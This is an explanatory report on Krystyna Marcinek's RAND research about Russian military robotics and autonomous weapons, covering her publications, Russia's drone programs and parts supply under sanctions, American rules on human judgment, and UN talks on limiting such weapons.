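# Krystyna Marcinek's RAND Research on Military AI and Autonomous Weapons

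## Marcinek's career, publications and basic terms

Krystyna Marcinek is a policy researcher from Poland who works at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. Marcinek studies Russia, European security and the effect of new technology on war. Marcinek's work on military technology focuses on what Russia wants from military robots and whether such weapons make war more likely.

Marcinek studied the question about Russia with a RAND colleague, Eugeniu Han. Their report, *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (2023), examines Russian thinking about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in war and assesses whether Moscow could build what its planners describe. Marcinek's doctoral dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), is about the likelihood of war. Marcinek submitted it in August 2023, almost three years before RAND published it on 9 July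 2026.

Both projects bear on whether replacing soldiers with machines makes wars easier to start. It may, because leaders would risk fewer of their own people, but this isn't obvious, since the other side can also build robots.

### Career

Marcinek holds an M.A. with honors in Russian, East European and Eurasian studies from Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Before joining RAND, Marcinek held analytical and advisory posts in the Polish Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and the Polish military. Those posts dealt mainly with Russian influence on the security of Poland and its region, and Russia has remained a main subject of Marcinek's published work.

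Marcinek went on to earn an M.Phil. and a Ph.D. in policy analysis at RAND's own graduate school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School and now the RAND School of Public Policy. The school was founded in 1970 and, according to its *Public Policy Graduate Programs* page, is the only graduate program in the United States inside a policy research organization. Its doctoral students can work on RAND projects as assistant policy researchers while they study.

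Marcinek held that title while also working as a research associate at the Center for Global Security Research, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which works for the nuclear security arm of the US Department of Energy. Marcinek's project there was a game-theoretic model of how unmanned military technology, including autonomous weapons, affects the chance that one state will use force against another. A game-theoretic model is a mathematical description of a choice in which each side's best action depends on what the other does. The dissertation centers on a model of this kind.

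The Livermore biography, which is still online, gives an outdated junior title. By May 2025 Marcinek was an associate policy researcher and also a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School. *Russia's Military After Ukraine* (2025), NSI's summary of a talk that Marcinek and three RAND colleagues gave on May 1, lists both titles.

### What a RAND report is

Much of RAND's research begins when a client, such as a government agency, foundation or private firm, pays for a study of a policy problem. The researchers do the work under their own names. RAND's catalog goes back to 1946, and most of its public research documents since 1998 are free to download.

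Sponsors who pay for a RAND study do not determine its conclusions, and RAND's publications carry a notice that they "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors." The findings are those of the named researchers, and publication does not make them RAND's official policy. Reviewers judge the quality and objectivity of the research, but their approval does not commit RAND to its recommendations. Two RAND teams can study the same problem and disagree, so it is more accurate to attribute a conclusion to Marcinek and Han than to RAND.

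Marcinek has published in three forms: the research report, the dissertation and the expert insights paper. RAND peer-reviews every research report, including the one by Marcinek and Han. A faculty committee at the school supervises, reviews and approves each dissertation. Marcinek's committee members were Angela O'Mahony (chair), Todd C. Helmus and Justin Grana. Papers in RAND's expert insights series offer perspectives on timely policy issues and may simply bring together earlier research.

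### Publications, 2020 to 2026

The earliest of the main publications is a paper on Russian subversion from February 2020, which Marcinek wrote with Andrew Radin and Alyssa Demus. The report with Han followed in March 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Marcinek then joined a much larger project on how Russia might rebuild its army once the war ends. Grisé, Cozad and colleagues (2024), in *Russia's Military After Ukraine*, were nine authors in all, and they identified four pathways that the rebuilding could take. (RAND's citation gives the year as 2024; the printed volume, of some 250 pages, carries a 2025 copyright.)

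The Ukrainian defense analyst Mykhailo Samus summarized the four pathways for the news outlet Espreso. The "Shoigu Plan", named after former defense minister Sergei Shoigu, would make the force both larger and better. Another pathway would return to older approaches, which Samus sees as a step back toward the Soviet army. The other two are a "new paradigm" of deep modernization and a new operational doctrine, which Samus connects with reform of the defense industry. Grisé and colleagues based the pathways on the history of Russian defense reforms, the performance of Russian forces in Ukraine, and political, economic, demographic, technical and diplomatic conditions.

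In the May 2025 talk, Marcinek and the other speakers concluded that a rebuilt Russian military would probably be a more dangerous opponent for Western forces however the war ended, despite serious structural problems such as the arms industry's dependence on federal spending. They also warned that Russia would probably draw different lessons from the war than Ukraine's Western supporters do. The summary of the talk gives these as joint conclusions and does not identify Marcinek's contribution.

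In *Polish Armed Forces Modernization* (2025), Marcinek and Boston describe Poland's plans to modernize and enlarge its armed forces and make a preliminary assessment of where American support would help most. A RAND newsletter item on the report, *Could Poland Become a Cornerstone of European Security?* (2025), gives the main recommendations: more dialogue with Polish counterparts, faster delivery of the American weapons Poland buys, and an American military presence in Poland that stays at its present strength or grows for a time. These steps are expected to help both in Europe and globally, because a Poland that carries more of the defense of NATO's eastern flank leaves American forces freer to act elsewhere.

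The dissertation, finished in 2023, is the latest of these works to appear. The list is incomplete, since NSI also credits Marcinek with co-authoring reports on information and cyber operations and on lessons from the war in Ukraine.

Very little of this work concerns AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. Two of the five works deal with AI at length, and both treat it as a component of weapons. Their policy advice touches on governance only marginally, chiefly where Marcinek and Han list tools that could hinder Russia's robotization: the enforcement of export controls (government limits on selling specified goods, software or know-how abroad) and immigration policies to prevent brain drain (the loss of skilled people to other countries). None of the five takes a position on regulating AI companies, on safety testing or on an arms control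 treaty for autonomous weapons.

Marcinek's work contains about as little on competition between the United States and China. The 2023 report describes China as ahead of Russia in military robotics and as a possible partner for Russia, and the 2025 talk lists it among several states whose relations with Moscow will shape the Russian army. The dissertation comes closest to the subject because it models major powers confronting each other over a third country and gives advice about American competitors in general, but it measures Russian public opinion. Other RAND researchers write a good deal about AI policy and about China, but their conclusions don't show what Marcinek thinks.

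### The 2020 paper on Russian subversion

*Understanding Russian Subversion* (Radin, Demus and Marcinek, 2020) is the best introduction to how Marcinek and close colleagues reason about Russia, although it is not about robots. It uses the term "subversion" for activities by which Russia tries to influence the domestic politics of the United States, its partners and its allies. Because the definition depends on an act's purpose and not its means, the paper covers military, economic, information, cyber and political subversion. Its examples include attempts to influence foreign elections.

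Radin and colleagues traced Russian subversion to several connected interests. The Kremlin wants to defend the country and the regime, and it wants other states to recognize Russia as a great power. It also seeks to keep a sphere of interest around its borders, stop the European Union and NATO from enlarging, and secure economic prosperity. Because different interests drive different operations, they rejected the idea that Russian subversion follows a single organizing principle. Central command is often weak, and Russia's capabilities vary widely by country and activity.

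If there is no single plan to defeat, a government has to protect many possible targets, and opening a new avenue may cost Russia less than closing an old one costs the West. Radin and colleagues therefore advised the United States to concentrate its help on the most vulnerable countries and institutions instead of trying to protect everything. The 2023 report makes a similar cost argument about cheap weapons used against expensive ones.

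Radin and colleagues argued that existing penalties for Russian subversion had failed because some hurt Russia too little to change its decisions and others were too loosely tied to any particular act. If a government imposes one package of sanctions for election interference, a cyberattack and a military intervention together, Moscow cannot tell what it would gain by stopping only one of them, and so has little reason to stop any. They recommended that each punishment answer a specific act, and that the government imposing it state openly what Russia must do to have it lifted.

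They emphasize speed in attribution, the public identification of who is responsible for an operation. Attribution makes a covert operation overt and harder to deny, which limits what the operation can achieve. But late attribution can do almost as much harm as none. If forged documents circulate before an election and the government names their source two months after the vote, voters will already have acted on them.

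This advice is in some tension with another of the paper's findings. Radin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows with much confidence when Russian subversion works, or how well, and they called for research on the question. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say what response would be proportionate or how much a quick attribution achieves, so the case for speed rests more on the logic of covert action than on measured effects. It would be unfair to expect a short synthesis of earlier work to close this gap.

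### From piloted drone to autonomous weapon

The later work on robots needs a few definitions, most of which a single drone can illustrate. In its simplest form, the drone carries a camera and a small bomb. A pilot some miles away watches the video, steers the aircraft, chooses a target and releases the bomb. This drone is an unmanned system, which is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether a remote human or software controls it.

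Now suppose that engineers add software that flies the drone, searches the ground and picks out what looks like a tank. The drone sends a picture to an operator, attacks if the operator approves, and otherwise keeps searching. Specialists call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. It can be a weak safeguard, because an operator who is tired, or who has two seconds to look at a blurred image, may approve nearly everything and the system would still meet the definition.

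In the last version, the operator launches the drone, perhaps after setting an area and a type of target, and the software chooses and attacks the targets. This makes the drone an autonomous weapons system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It still meets this definition if a supervisor has a stop button, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. A drone that only flies itself home, or a missile that homes in on a target a pilot has chosen, falls outside the definition because the machine does not select a target.

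RAND's summary of the dissertation uses the term more loosely, describing autonomous weapons systems as military robots under the control of AI algorithms. Taken literally, this description would include a drone that waits for human approval, since algorithms control nearly everything it does except the final decision. The difference matters for arguments about war because a remotely piloted drone already keeps its operator out of danger. If leaders become more willing to fight because fewer of their own soldiers will die, full autonomy may not be necessary for that effect.

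Augmentation means using machines to help soldiers do their work, as when an infantry unit keeps its scouts and gives them a drone to look over the next hill. Substitution means using machines in place of soldiers, as when the army sends the drone over the hill and no longer sends scouts. Russian writers use the term robotization for the general process of giving unmanned systems military tasks that soldiers now do.

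Substitution and autonomy can vary separately. A remotely piloted drone can take a scout's place at the front, although the army still needs a pilot and mechanics. An autonomous weapon can fight beside a full infantry unit without replacing anyone. Marcinek and Han therefore examined both how much autonomy the Russian military would grant its machines and how far it would go in replacing people. They concluded that it leans toward substitution, and that Russian leaders might accept fully autonomous systems if the technology became good enough.

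## Why Russia wants robots to replace soldiers

Marcinek and Han began their study before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They read Russian scientific articles and official documents on robotics and technological development to work out what the Russian military wants robots to do. Re: Russia's *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a detailed review of their report, traces the military's interest in robots to the 2008 war with Georgia, when Russia had one Soviet-era drone system and Georgia had 40 Israeli drones.

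### What Russian writing shows about intentions

Articles in military journals show which ideas Russian officers and researchers take seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what the state will buy. An officer who praises robot tanks may be describing a plan or lobbying for one, and a foreign reader often cannot tell which.

Official documents are stronger evidence, but some of the most important are secret. One is the Defense Ministry's 2014 program for aerial, ground and maritime robots, which was to run until 2025. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, discusses it in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). He adds that less information about Russian military AI has become public since the invasion.

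Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, analyzed Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. They caution that Russian scholarly debate does not fully match the ministry's preparations. While theorists discussed futuristic wars, the military kept developing weapons for nuclear deterrence and limited high-tech wars. The journals are still useful for following the general direction of Russian research, as War on the Rocks points out, but they don't show how far or how fast the army will go.

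Marcinek and Han began their work before the invasion, but prewar articles are still a fair guide to what the Russian military elite believes, whether or not the beliefs are sound. The American research organization CNA (2025) judges that most of this elite think the war confirmed their earlier ideas, and that they blame their failures mainly on poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine. CNA calls this a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism."

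### The argument for an asymmetric response

The Russian argument for robots begins with money, because the United States can outspend Russia. If Russia tried to match each new American weapon, it would lose an expensive race. Some Russian strategists conclude that the military should look for an asymmetric response, meaning cheap capabilities that make a stronger rival's expensive weapons uneconomical. Marcinek and Han saw a growing consensus in Russia that robots and AI might be that response, because they promise a fairly cheap but capable force.

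Puranen and Kukkola found similar beliefs in Russia and China about the economic benefits of autonomous weapons. The Chinese writers they cite say that an aircraft without a pilot aboard saves money because it needs no pressurized cockpit or other life support. They add that its operators need simpler training, and that a fully autonomous machine needs no training because engineers can copy the software from one machine to the next.

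Robots would also make Russia less dependent on soldiers. Marcinek and Han point to the poor performance and low morale of Russian troops in Ukraine, and Re: Russia's review adds that heavy casualties in foreign wars are politically damaging. Elhefnawy (2023), in *The Russian Armed Forces' Robotization Aspirations*, a blog post on the report, also points to population, comparing Russia's roughly 150 million people with some 900 million in NATO and 1.4 billion in China. A government short of willing soldiers may want robots even if they cost more than the soldiers they replace.

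Other specialists support parts of this account. The British institute Chatham House (2021) found that Russia's General Staff had repeatedly expressed interest in technologies that multiply the strength of its forces and could serve as asymmetric responses to high-tech adversaries. Puranen and Kukkola are more guarded, noting that Russian authors do not often explicitly connect AI with an asymmetric response. The idea appears indirectly, for example in claims that a relatively small investment in AI could neutralize an enemy's military power.

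A wish for asymmetry also does not lead automatically to robots. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), an earlier commentary, predicted that Russia would not compete with American autonomous weapons and would probably invest in other areas. It stressed Russia's interest in AI for information warfare. The American think tank FPRI (2022) counted a perceived need to catch up with the United States and China among Russia's motives for developing AI, which suggests that Russia was still trying to compete with them. "Growing consensus" may therefore be too strong a term for what was one influential view among several.

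The claim that robots are cheap is also open to doubt. According to Re: Russia's review, Russian researchers complained that robotic systems cost too much for mass use, broke down often and performed worse than systems with human operators. This criticism may apply less to small flying drones than to unmanned tanks, which still need armor, an engine and a gun.

### When a cheap drone wins the exchange

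To illustrate the cost argument with invented numbers, suppose Russia launches a $20,000 drone and the defender shoots it down with a $1 million interceptor missile. The defender has spent 50 times as much as Russia, even though the drone hit nothing. The defender may also run out of missiles, which are slow to build.

Firing the missile is sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a $10 million radar. But each sensible decision leaves the defender poorer relative to the attacker. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget could sustain a cost ratio of ten to one for as long as the attacker could keep launching, but not a ratio of fifty to one.

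The argument fails if the defender can destroy a drone for less than the attacker paid for it. The defender's cost per drone destroyed is the price of a shot divided by the chance that it hits. If small interceptor drones cost $5,000 each and half of them hit, the defender pays $10,000 to destroy a $20,000 drone. The two sides break even when a quarter of the interceptors hit. These figures leave out the radars and crews that any defense needs. The attacker can respond with faster drones or decoys, so either side's advantage may not last.

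For this reason, Marcinek and Han recommend more research on where Russia might see an opportunity to use its robots, and they suggest that sharing counter-drone capabilities could remove such opportunities. The United States has since made these defenses a priority. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the work to speed up. Moving faster will not change the relative costs, however, unless the new defenses are also cheap to use.

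Cheap weapons can also win by numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a later RAND analysis in which 300 high-quality autonomous fighter jets fight 950 simpler drones. The jets can destroy nine drones for every jet lost, but the drones still win. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the time of the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 1 × 950², or 902,500.

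The model squares the numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A ninefold advantage in quality is therefore worth only as much as a threefold advantage in numbers, and the drones win if each costs less than about a third as much as a jet. But the model assumes that all the aircraft can fight at once. If limited range or jammed communications make the drones arrive a few at a time, their numbers should no longer be squared. The comparison is then closer to 9 × 300 against 950, and the jets win easily.

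### Replacing soldiers or helping them

Marcinek and Han write that Russia wants machines to replace soldiers, while the United States stresses using machines to augment them. The Russian military expects machines to take over many combat, reconnaissance and support roles. According to Elhefnawy's summary, Russian planners hoped to field large numbers of ground robots, such as unmanned tanks, sooner than Western planners did.

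In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) reported the Defense Ministry's position that AI should give commanders better information and help them decide faster, not replace people. But Bendett also found that the military sees robots as eventual replacements for human fighters in dangerous assignments. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which resembles the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would in time replace human fighters altogether.

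Separating command from combat resolves much of this conflict. A general could use AI as an adviser and still send robots instead of infantry to clear a trench. The Russian authors Puranen and Kukkola read give AI a supporting role in command and expect battlefield robots to replace human specialists and costly platforms, such as large crewed vehicles and aircraft. This supports Marcinek and Han's conclusion about replacing fighters, but that conclusion does not extend to commanders.

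Analysts disagree about whether Russia is unusual. Bendett considers Russian thinking about AI consistent with that of other major powers, and expects machines to replace humans only in the long term. War on the Rocks likewise compares the direction of Russian military thinking with that of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and China. If most advanced militaries expect machines to do more of the fighting eventually, Russia and the United States may differ only in emphasis and timing.

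Elhefnawy raises a different objection, that the plan looks like a hope for "wonder weapons" to rescue a worsening security position. He finds it implausible that Russia would overtake richer countries in a field where it trails them. Marcinek and Han acknowledge that Russia lags, but its planners can sincerely want something they are unlikely to achieve, so the objection bears more on the plan than on the account of what they want. At the time of the 2023 study, Russia's official goal was for robotic systems to make up 30% of its weapons by 2025.

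### Full autonomy and the American rule on human judgment

The other contrast concerns autonomy. Re: Russia's review and Elhefnawy both describe Russia as more willing than Western governments to let machines use force without a human in the loop. Marcinek and Han themselves say only that Russian leaders might endorse full autonomy if it becomes technologically feasible, not that they have adopted it as policy.

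American policy is more permissive than this contrast may suggest. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive was still in force in mid-2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill. The bill would write the requirement into law and explain it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the system selected its targets. An autonomous weapon could meet these conditions if a supervisor had a stop button. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon,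 but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

The committee also proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. The United States, one side of Marcinek and Han's comparison, has thus moved toward wider use of the same weapons since 2023.

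Official Russian statements can sound stricter than the American directive. Ministry officials told the public that a human commander always makes the final decision. Bendett told Breaking Defense (2021) that such statements pointed to "a US-like approach with a human firmly in the loop." Some Russian military writers give a technical reason for this caution, arguing that software learns only from its training examples, while an officer draws on a lifetime of experience that no program can contain. A ministry document from 2022 also provides for human control over many aspects of military AI.

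Such promises are easy to make, and the ministry made the document public at the United Nations, where it had diplomats to impress. Bendett also found Russian experts who believe the military intends to hand decisions over entirely to machines. One practical reason to do so is that combat may move too fast for a person to make a sound final decision. The writers whom Puranen and Kukkola studied expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and some have warned since the early 2020s about the ethical risks of AI in combat.

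Russia's nuclear arsenal provides a little evidence that it shows restraint in automating weapons. Russia still maintains Perimeter, a Cold War system for launching a nuclear strike if its leaders can no longer give orders. Fox News quotes Bendett's view that keeping Perimeter implies a preference for semiautomatic over fully automated systems. That preference may not extend to drones with small bombs, where a mistake would do far less damage.

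On balance, the evidence supports Marcinek and Han's cautious claim that Russian leaders might accept full autonomy. It gives less support to a sharp contrast with the United States, whose rules do not rule out autonomous weapons. The two countries could still differ because Russia is in a weaker position. Bendett warns that the further Moscow believes it has fallen behind the West, the more risk it may accept in using AI.

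### Civilian harm and testing in combat

American researchers name reducing civilian casualties as one aim of military robotics. According to Re: Russia's review, Marcinek and Han did not find this aim stated explicitly in Russian research, although Russian writers assume that AI will get better at telling military targets from civilian ones.

Whether an army says it aims to protect civilians is weak evidence of how it will behave, and an army that says so may still kill many of them. Bendett describes Russian ministry research on minimizing damage and managing the risks of autonomous systems, which at least overlaps with protecting civilians. The official who predicted the end of human fighters also expected robots to act more selectively than people. Neither example shows that protecting civilians shapes the design of Russian weapons.

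The concern grows when an army tests unfinished systems in a war. Software needs many examples from realistic conditions to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and an army can collect them on a battlefield. But the software's errors can kill civilians while it is still learning.

Marcinek and Han found that Russia uses its combat deployments to test new systems and new ways of using them. The state arms company Rostec announced in February 2021 that it had tested two attack drones, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria, according to Chatham House. In February 2023 the politician Dmitry Rogozin announced that several Marker ground robots had arrived in the Donbas region of Ukraine. According to CNAS's *Bureaucrat’s Gambit* (2023), he promised to load the robots with target images and combat algorithms and fit them with antitank weapons. This announcement of a trial does not show that the robots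 fought well or at all.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a more systematic Russian effort, begun in 2025, to collect drone video, operators' control data and the results of strikes. The military uses the data to assess pilots, and developers use it to improve AI software, so continued fighting can lead to better systems.

Re: Russia's review goes further, suggesting that Russia could enter a conflict solely to test weapons. The examples show only a military learning from wars it was already fighting for other reasons, and the lessons would have to be very valuable to justify a new war. Testing is more plausible as an additional reason for a small intervention that leaders already favor.

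### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the work. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia blocked adoption of the rules of procedure, and delegates lost much of the first day before agreeing to continue informally, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

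The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia can't block a resolution there. According to AlgeriaTech, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution that set up further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A Russian diplomat quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* described human control as the priority of "many delegations," which sounds less committed than the Defense Ministry's assurances at home.

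A group of government experts working under the convention finished three years of talks on September 5, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the group's final report significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating legally binding rules.

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and gave themselves two years. They left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse."

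Russia's conduct in these talks fits Marcinek and Han's view that its leaders want to keep the option of full autonomy. But the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, so this conduct is poor evidence that Russia is unusual in wanting that option. In December 2024, however, Russia was one of only three states to vote against holding more consultations.

Marcinek has no known public position on a treaty. In the dissertation, Marcinek advises the United States to deter its rivals through better technology. Marcinek has not published a comparison of deterrence and arms control, so this advice does not necessarily show a preference for deterrence.

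## Whether sanctions can stop Russia from building military robots

In the second half of their report, Marcinek and Han asked whether Russia could build the robots its planners want. They doubted it, because they expected the 2022 sanctions and export controls to deepen Russia's existing weaknesses, but they thought it might still succeed in a few narrow fields. Since then, Russia has built cheap drones in enormous numbers, and one model probably selects its own targets. These drones depend on foreign electronics, many of them from American companies.

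### Russia's record and the 30% target

After the 2008 war with Georgia exposed Russia's lack of drones, the Defense Ministry spent 5 billion rubles developing its own. These drones did not meet the required standard, according to Re: Russia, and in 2009 the ministry had to buy drones from Israel. By 2010 the border service and the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, had some Russian-made models. The first armed Russian drone entered service only in late 2020, nearly two decades after the United States first used one in combat. The state weapons program for 2018 to 2027 made drones, combat robots and AI a priority, whereas the previous one had spent very little on robotics.

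Marcinek and Han thought that Russia could reach its official target of 30% robotic systems by 2025 only on paper. Russian documents use terms such as "robotic systems" and "artificial intelligence" for equipment that merely automates a task a crew used to do by hand. For example, if 500 of an army's 10,000 weapons systems are unmanned, its true share is 5%. Relabeling 2,500 guns with automated aiming as robotic would raise the share to 30% without adding any robots.

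The war has made the target even harder to interpret. Russia now uses so many disposable drones that it could easily pass 30% by counting each one as a weapons system, even though crews still operate its tanks and guns.

### What Russia needs in order to innovate

Most Russian robots imitated Western models. A country can copy a drone without much of an innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, arms makers, armed forces and rules that together produce new technology. Developing a new generation of AI-driven weapons is harder because a programmer's software has to reach an arms maker, soldiers have to try the result, and their complaints have to get back to the programmer. Marcinek and Han therefore studied the people and components in such a system and the research networks and institutions that connect them.

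Skilled people are Russia's main strength. More than a third of its students graduate in science, engineering or mathematics, compared with 18% in the United States, according to Re: Russia's summary, though the teaching is not as good as in the West. But many scientists emigrate. The summary gives figures of 14,000 for 2012 and 70,000 for 2021. The American Foreign Policy Council quotes Valentin Parmon, a vice president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as saying that Russia had lost 50,000 scientific workers in about five years. The two sources' figures must measure different things, since 70,000 in one year is more than 50,000 in five. Neither source's figures show how many of the emigrants worked on robots.

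Sanctions affect the emigration of specialists in two opposite ways. A weaker economy gives them a reason to leave Russia, but poverty and visa restrictions can also keep them there. Re: Russia's summary suggests that the generation now entering the labor market may find it harder to leave than the last one did, which would slow the brain drain.

Components were a more obvious weakness. Up to 80% of the parts in Russian robotic systems came from abroad, a dependence that export controls target directly. Russia also lagged in making semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips, although its scientists still contributed to research on them.

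Russia produced a small share of the world's robotics research, mostly with Western universities, and those collaborations ended after the invasion. Within Russia, universities had little contact with the private firms making the fastest progress in AI, and corruption was a further problem.

The armed forces also have to give honest feedback, and some evidence suggests they did not. Bendett (2022), in *To Robot or Not to Robot*, described Russian media reports of prewar drone exercises. In these reports, the drones always found the enemy, and the troops playing the enemy rarely tried to counter them. An army that tests its machines this way learns little about their faults until it faces a real opponent.

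### How Marcinek and Han expected Russia to respond

Marcinek and Han expected Moscow to try to limit these losses. The government was already using incentives and restrictions to keep specialists in the country. It might turn to cyber theft, industrial espionage and covert supply chains to get hardware and software, as the Soviet Union had done. Collaboration with China might partly offset the weakness of Russia's own research networks. They also thought robotics and AI could produce some pockets of excellence, narrow fields in which a country performs well despite lagging overall.

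CNA later described how Russian arms makers were getting around the controls. They replaced some Western parts with Russian ones, imported others through countries that had not imposed sanctions, and bought from friendly countries or set up joint projects with them. Much of this was ordinary trade, so it was less secretive than what Marcinek and Han had described.

### What Russia has built

The most detailed test of these expectations is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), from the American think tank CSIS. It draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, Ukrainian records of captured drones, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

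Volunteers built the first Molniya, a small attack drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. It reached the front by May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production. The basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with around $50,000 for the older Lancet drone. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

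All the Molniyas now in mass production have simple AI. The operator locks onto a target, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, software tracks the target in the camera image and completes the attack. This solves the jamming problem at very low cost. The Molniya is still not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target.

Ukrainian specialists who took apart the V2U drones they recovered in October and November 2025 found no modem or other means of contact with an operator. The drone has an American Nvidia computing module on a Chinese circuit board, and reportedly runs software trained to recognize vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

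The missing modem is good evidence of autonomy, because nobody can steer a drone that cannot receive a signal. Bondar's most dramatic example is weaker evidence, because an operator could have ordered what the drones did. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us from June and July of that year still carried modems. Bondar acknowledges that the idea that the drones coordinate by recognizing painted marks on each other's wings is an inference from their behavior.

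Russia's more traditional arms projects did worse. Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, had promised drone swarms controlled by a single operator, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded them. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drones. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy after it lost a major investor and its subcontractors sued.

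*Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army paper, also gives a mixed account. It cites an estimate that Russia used Chinese parts and designs to produce up to 2 million small drones in 2025, but says Russian AI lags because of sanctions, capital flight and the departure of computer specialists. It also describes the military as resistant to ideas from below. That may be true of many units, but the history of the Molniya is a strong counterexample.

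Russia has planned more than it has achieved so far. Under a draft strategy, it would produce about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, apparently not counting the small disposable ones. The government also wants 15,500 AI specialists to graduate each year by then, up from 3,048 in 2022. The 30% target is a good reason to wait and see what Russia counts toward these goals.

### Where the parts come from

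Bondar also searched Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons and selected the 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors, or about 56% of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9%.

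The database covers only foreign parts, so it cannot show whether Russia still imports 80% of its components. It records where a company has its headquarters, not where it made the chip or who sold it to Russia. The percentages are shares of the parts listed in the database, so a chip from a rare prototype may count as much as one that Russia puts in thousands of drones.

China is much more important as a route for these parts than as a manufacturer of them. After 2022, direct exports from Western countries to Russia fell sharply while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. An American chip might go from a wholesaler to a trader in Hong Kong, then to a second trader, then to a Russian factory. The manufacturer may know only the first buyer. Bondar calls China the main channel for such components, which fits the finding that few of the AI parts are Chinese.

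The mix of Chinese and Western parts also differs from drone to drone, even among the Geran drones, which Russia developed from Iran's Shahed. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2. Russia can get Chinese parts without the gray-market schemes that make Western ones more expensive and harder to deliver. But Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026) reports that American companies made more than three-quarters of the components in the onboard computer of the newer, jet-powered Geran-4. Russia has replaced some of the Geran-4's other parts, and Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026) describes a version with a locally produced engine.

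Russia still gets Western parts quickly. Ukrainian intelligence found months-old American and European components in a Geran-4 that Ukrainian forces shot down near Kyiv in mid-August 2026 (Yurchenko, 2026, *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*). Some of the American chips were dated March 2026, so Russia obtained them, built the drone and launched it within about five months. This suggests that it is not just using up old stocks. Ukraine has an interest in showing that parts get past sanctions, but the dates on the chips are hard to explain in any other way.

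### What they foresaw and what they missed

Marcinek and Han were right that Russia would remain dependent on foreign components, build covert supply chains and turn to China. They also seem to have been right to allow for pockets of excellence, since small attack drones have become one. Kronshtadt's decline fits their low opinion of Russian institutions. So does Chatham House's (2025) judgment that Russia's arms industry faces "innovation stagnation" and will probably concentrate on proven systems, though it can keep making weapons that are "good enough" to threaten others.

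They were less successful in predicting how Russia would innovate. They expected the links between firms, researchers and soldiers to remain weak, but the war created new ones outside the official system. In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, a volunteer group that trains drone operators and develops equipment. It went on to open centers in about 20 Russian cities. In August 2025 it agreed with the arms maker Kalashnikov to pick independent designers' drones for mass production. The Defense Ministry partly modeled its elite drone center, Rubicon, on such groups.

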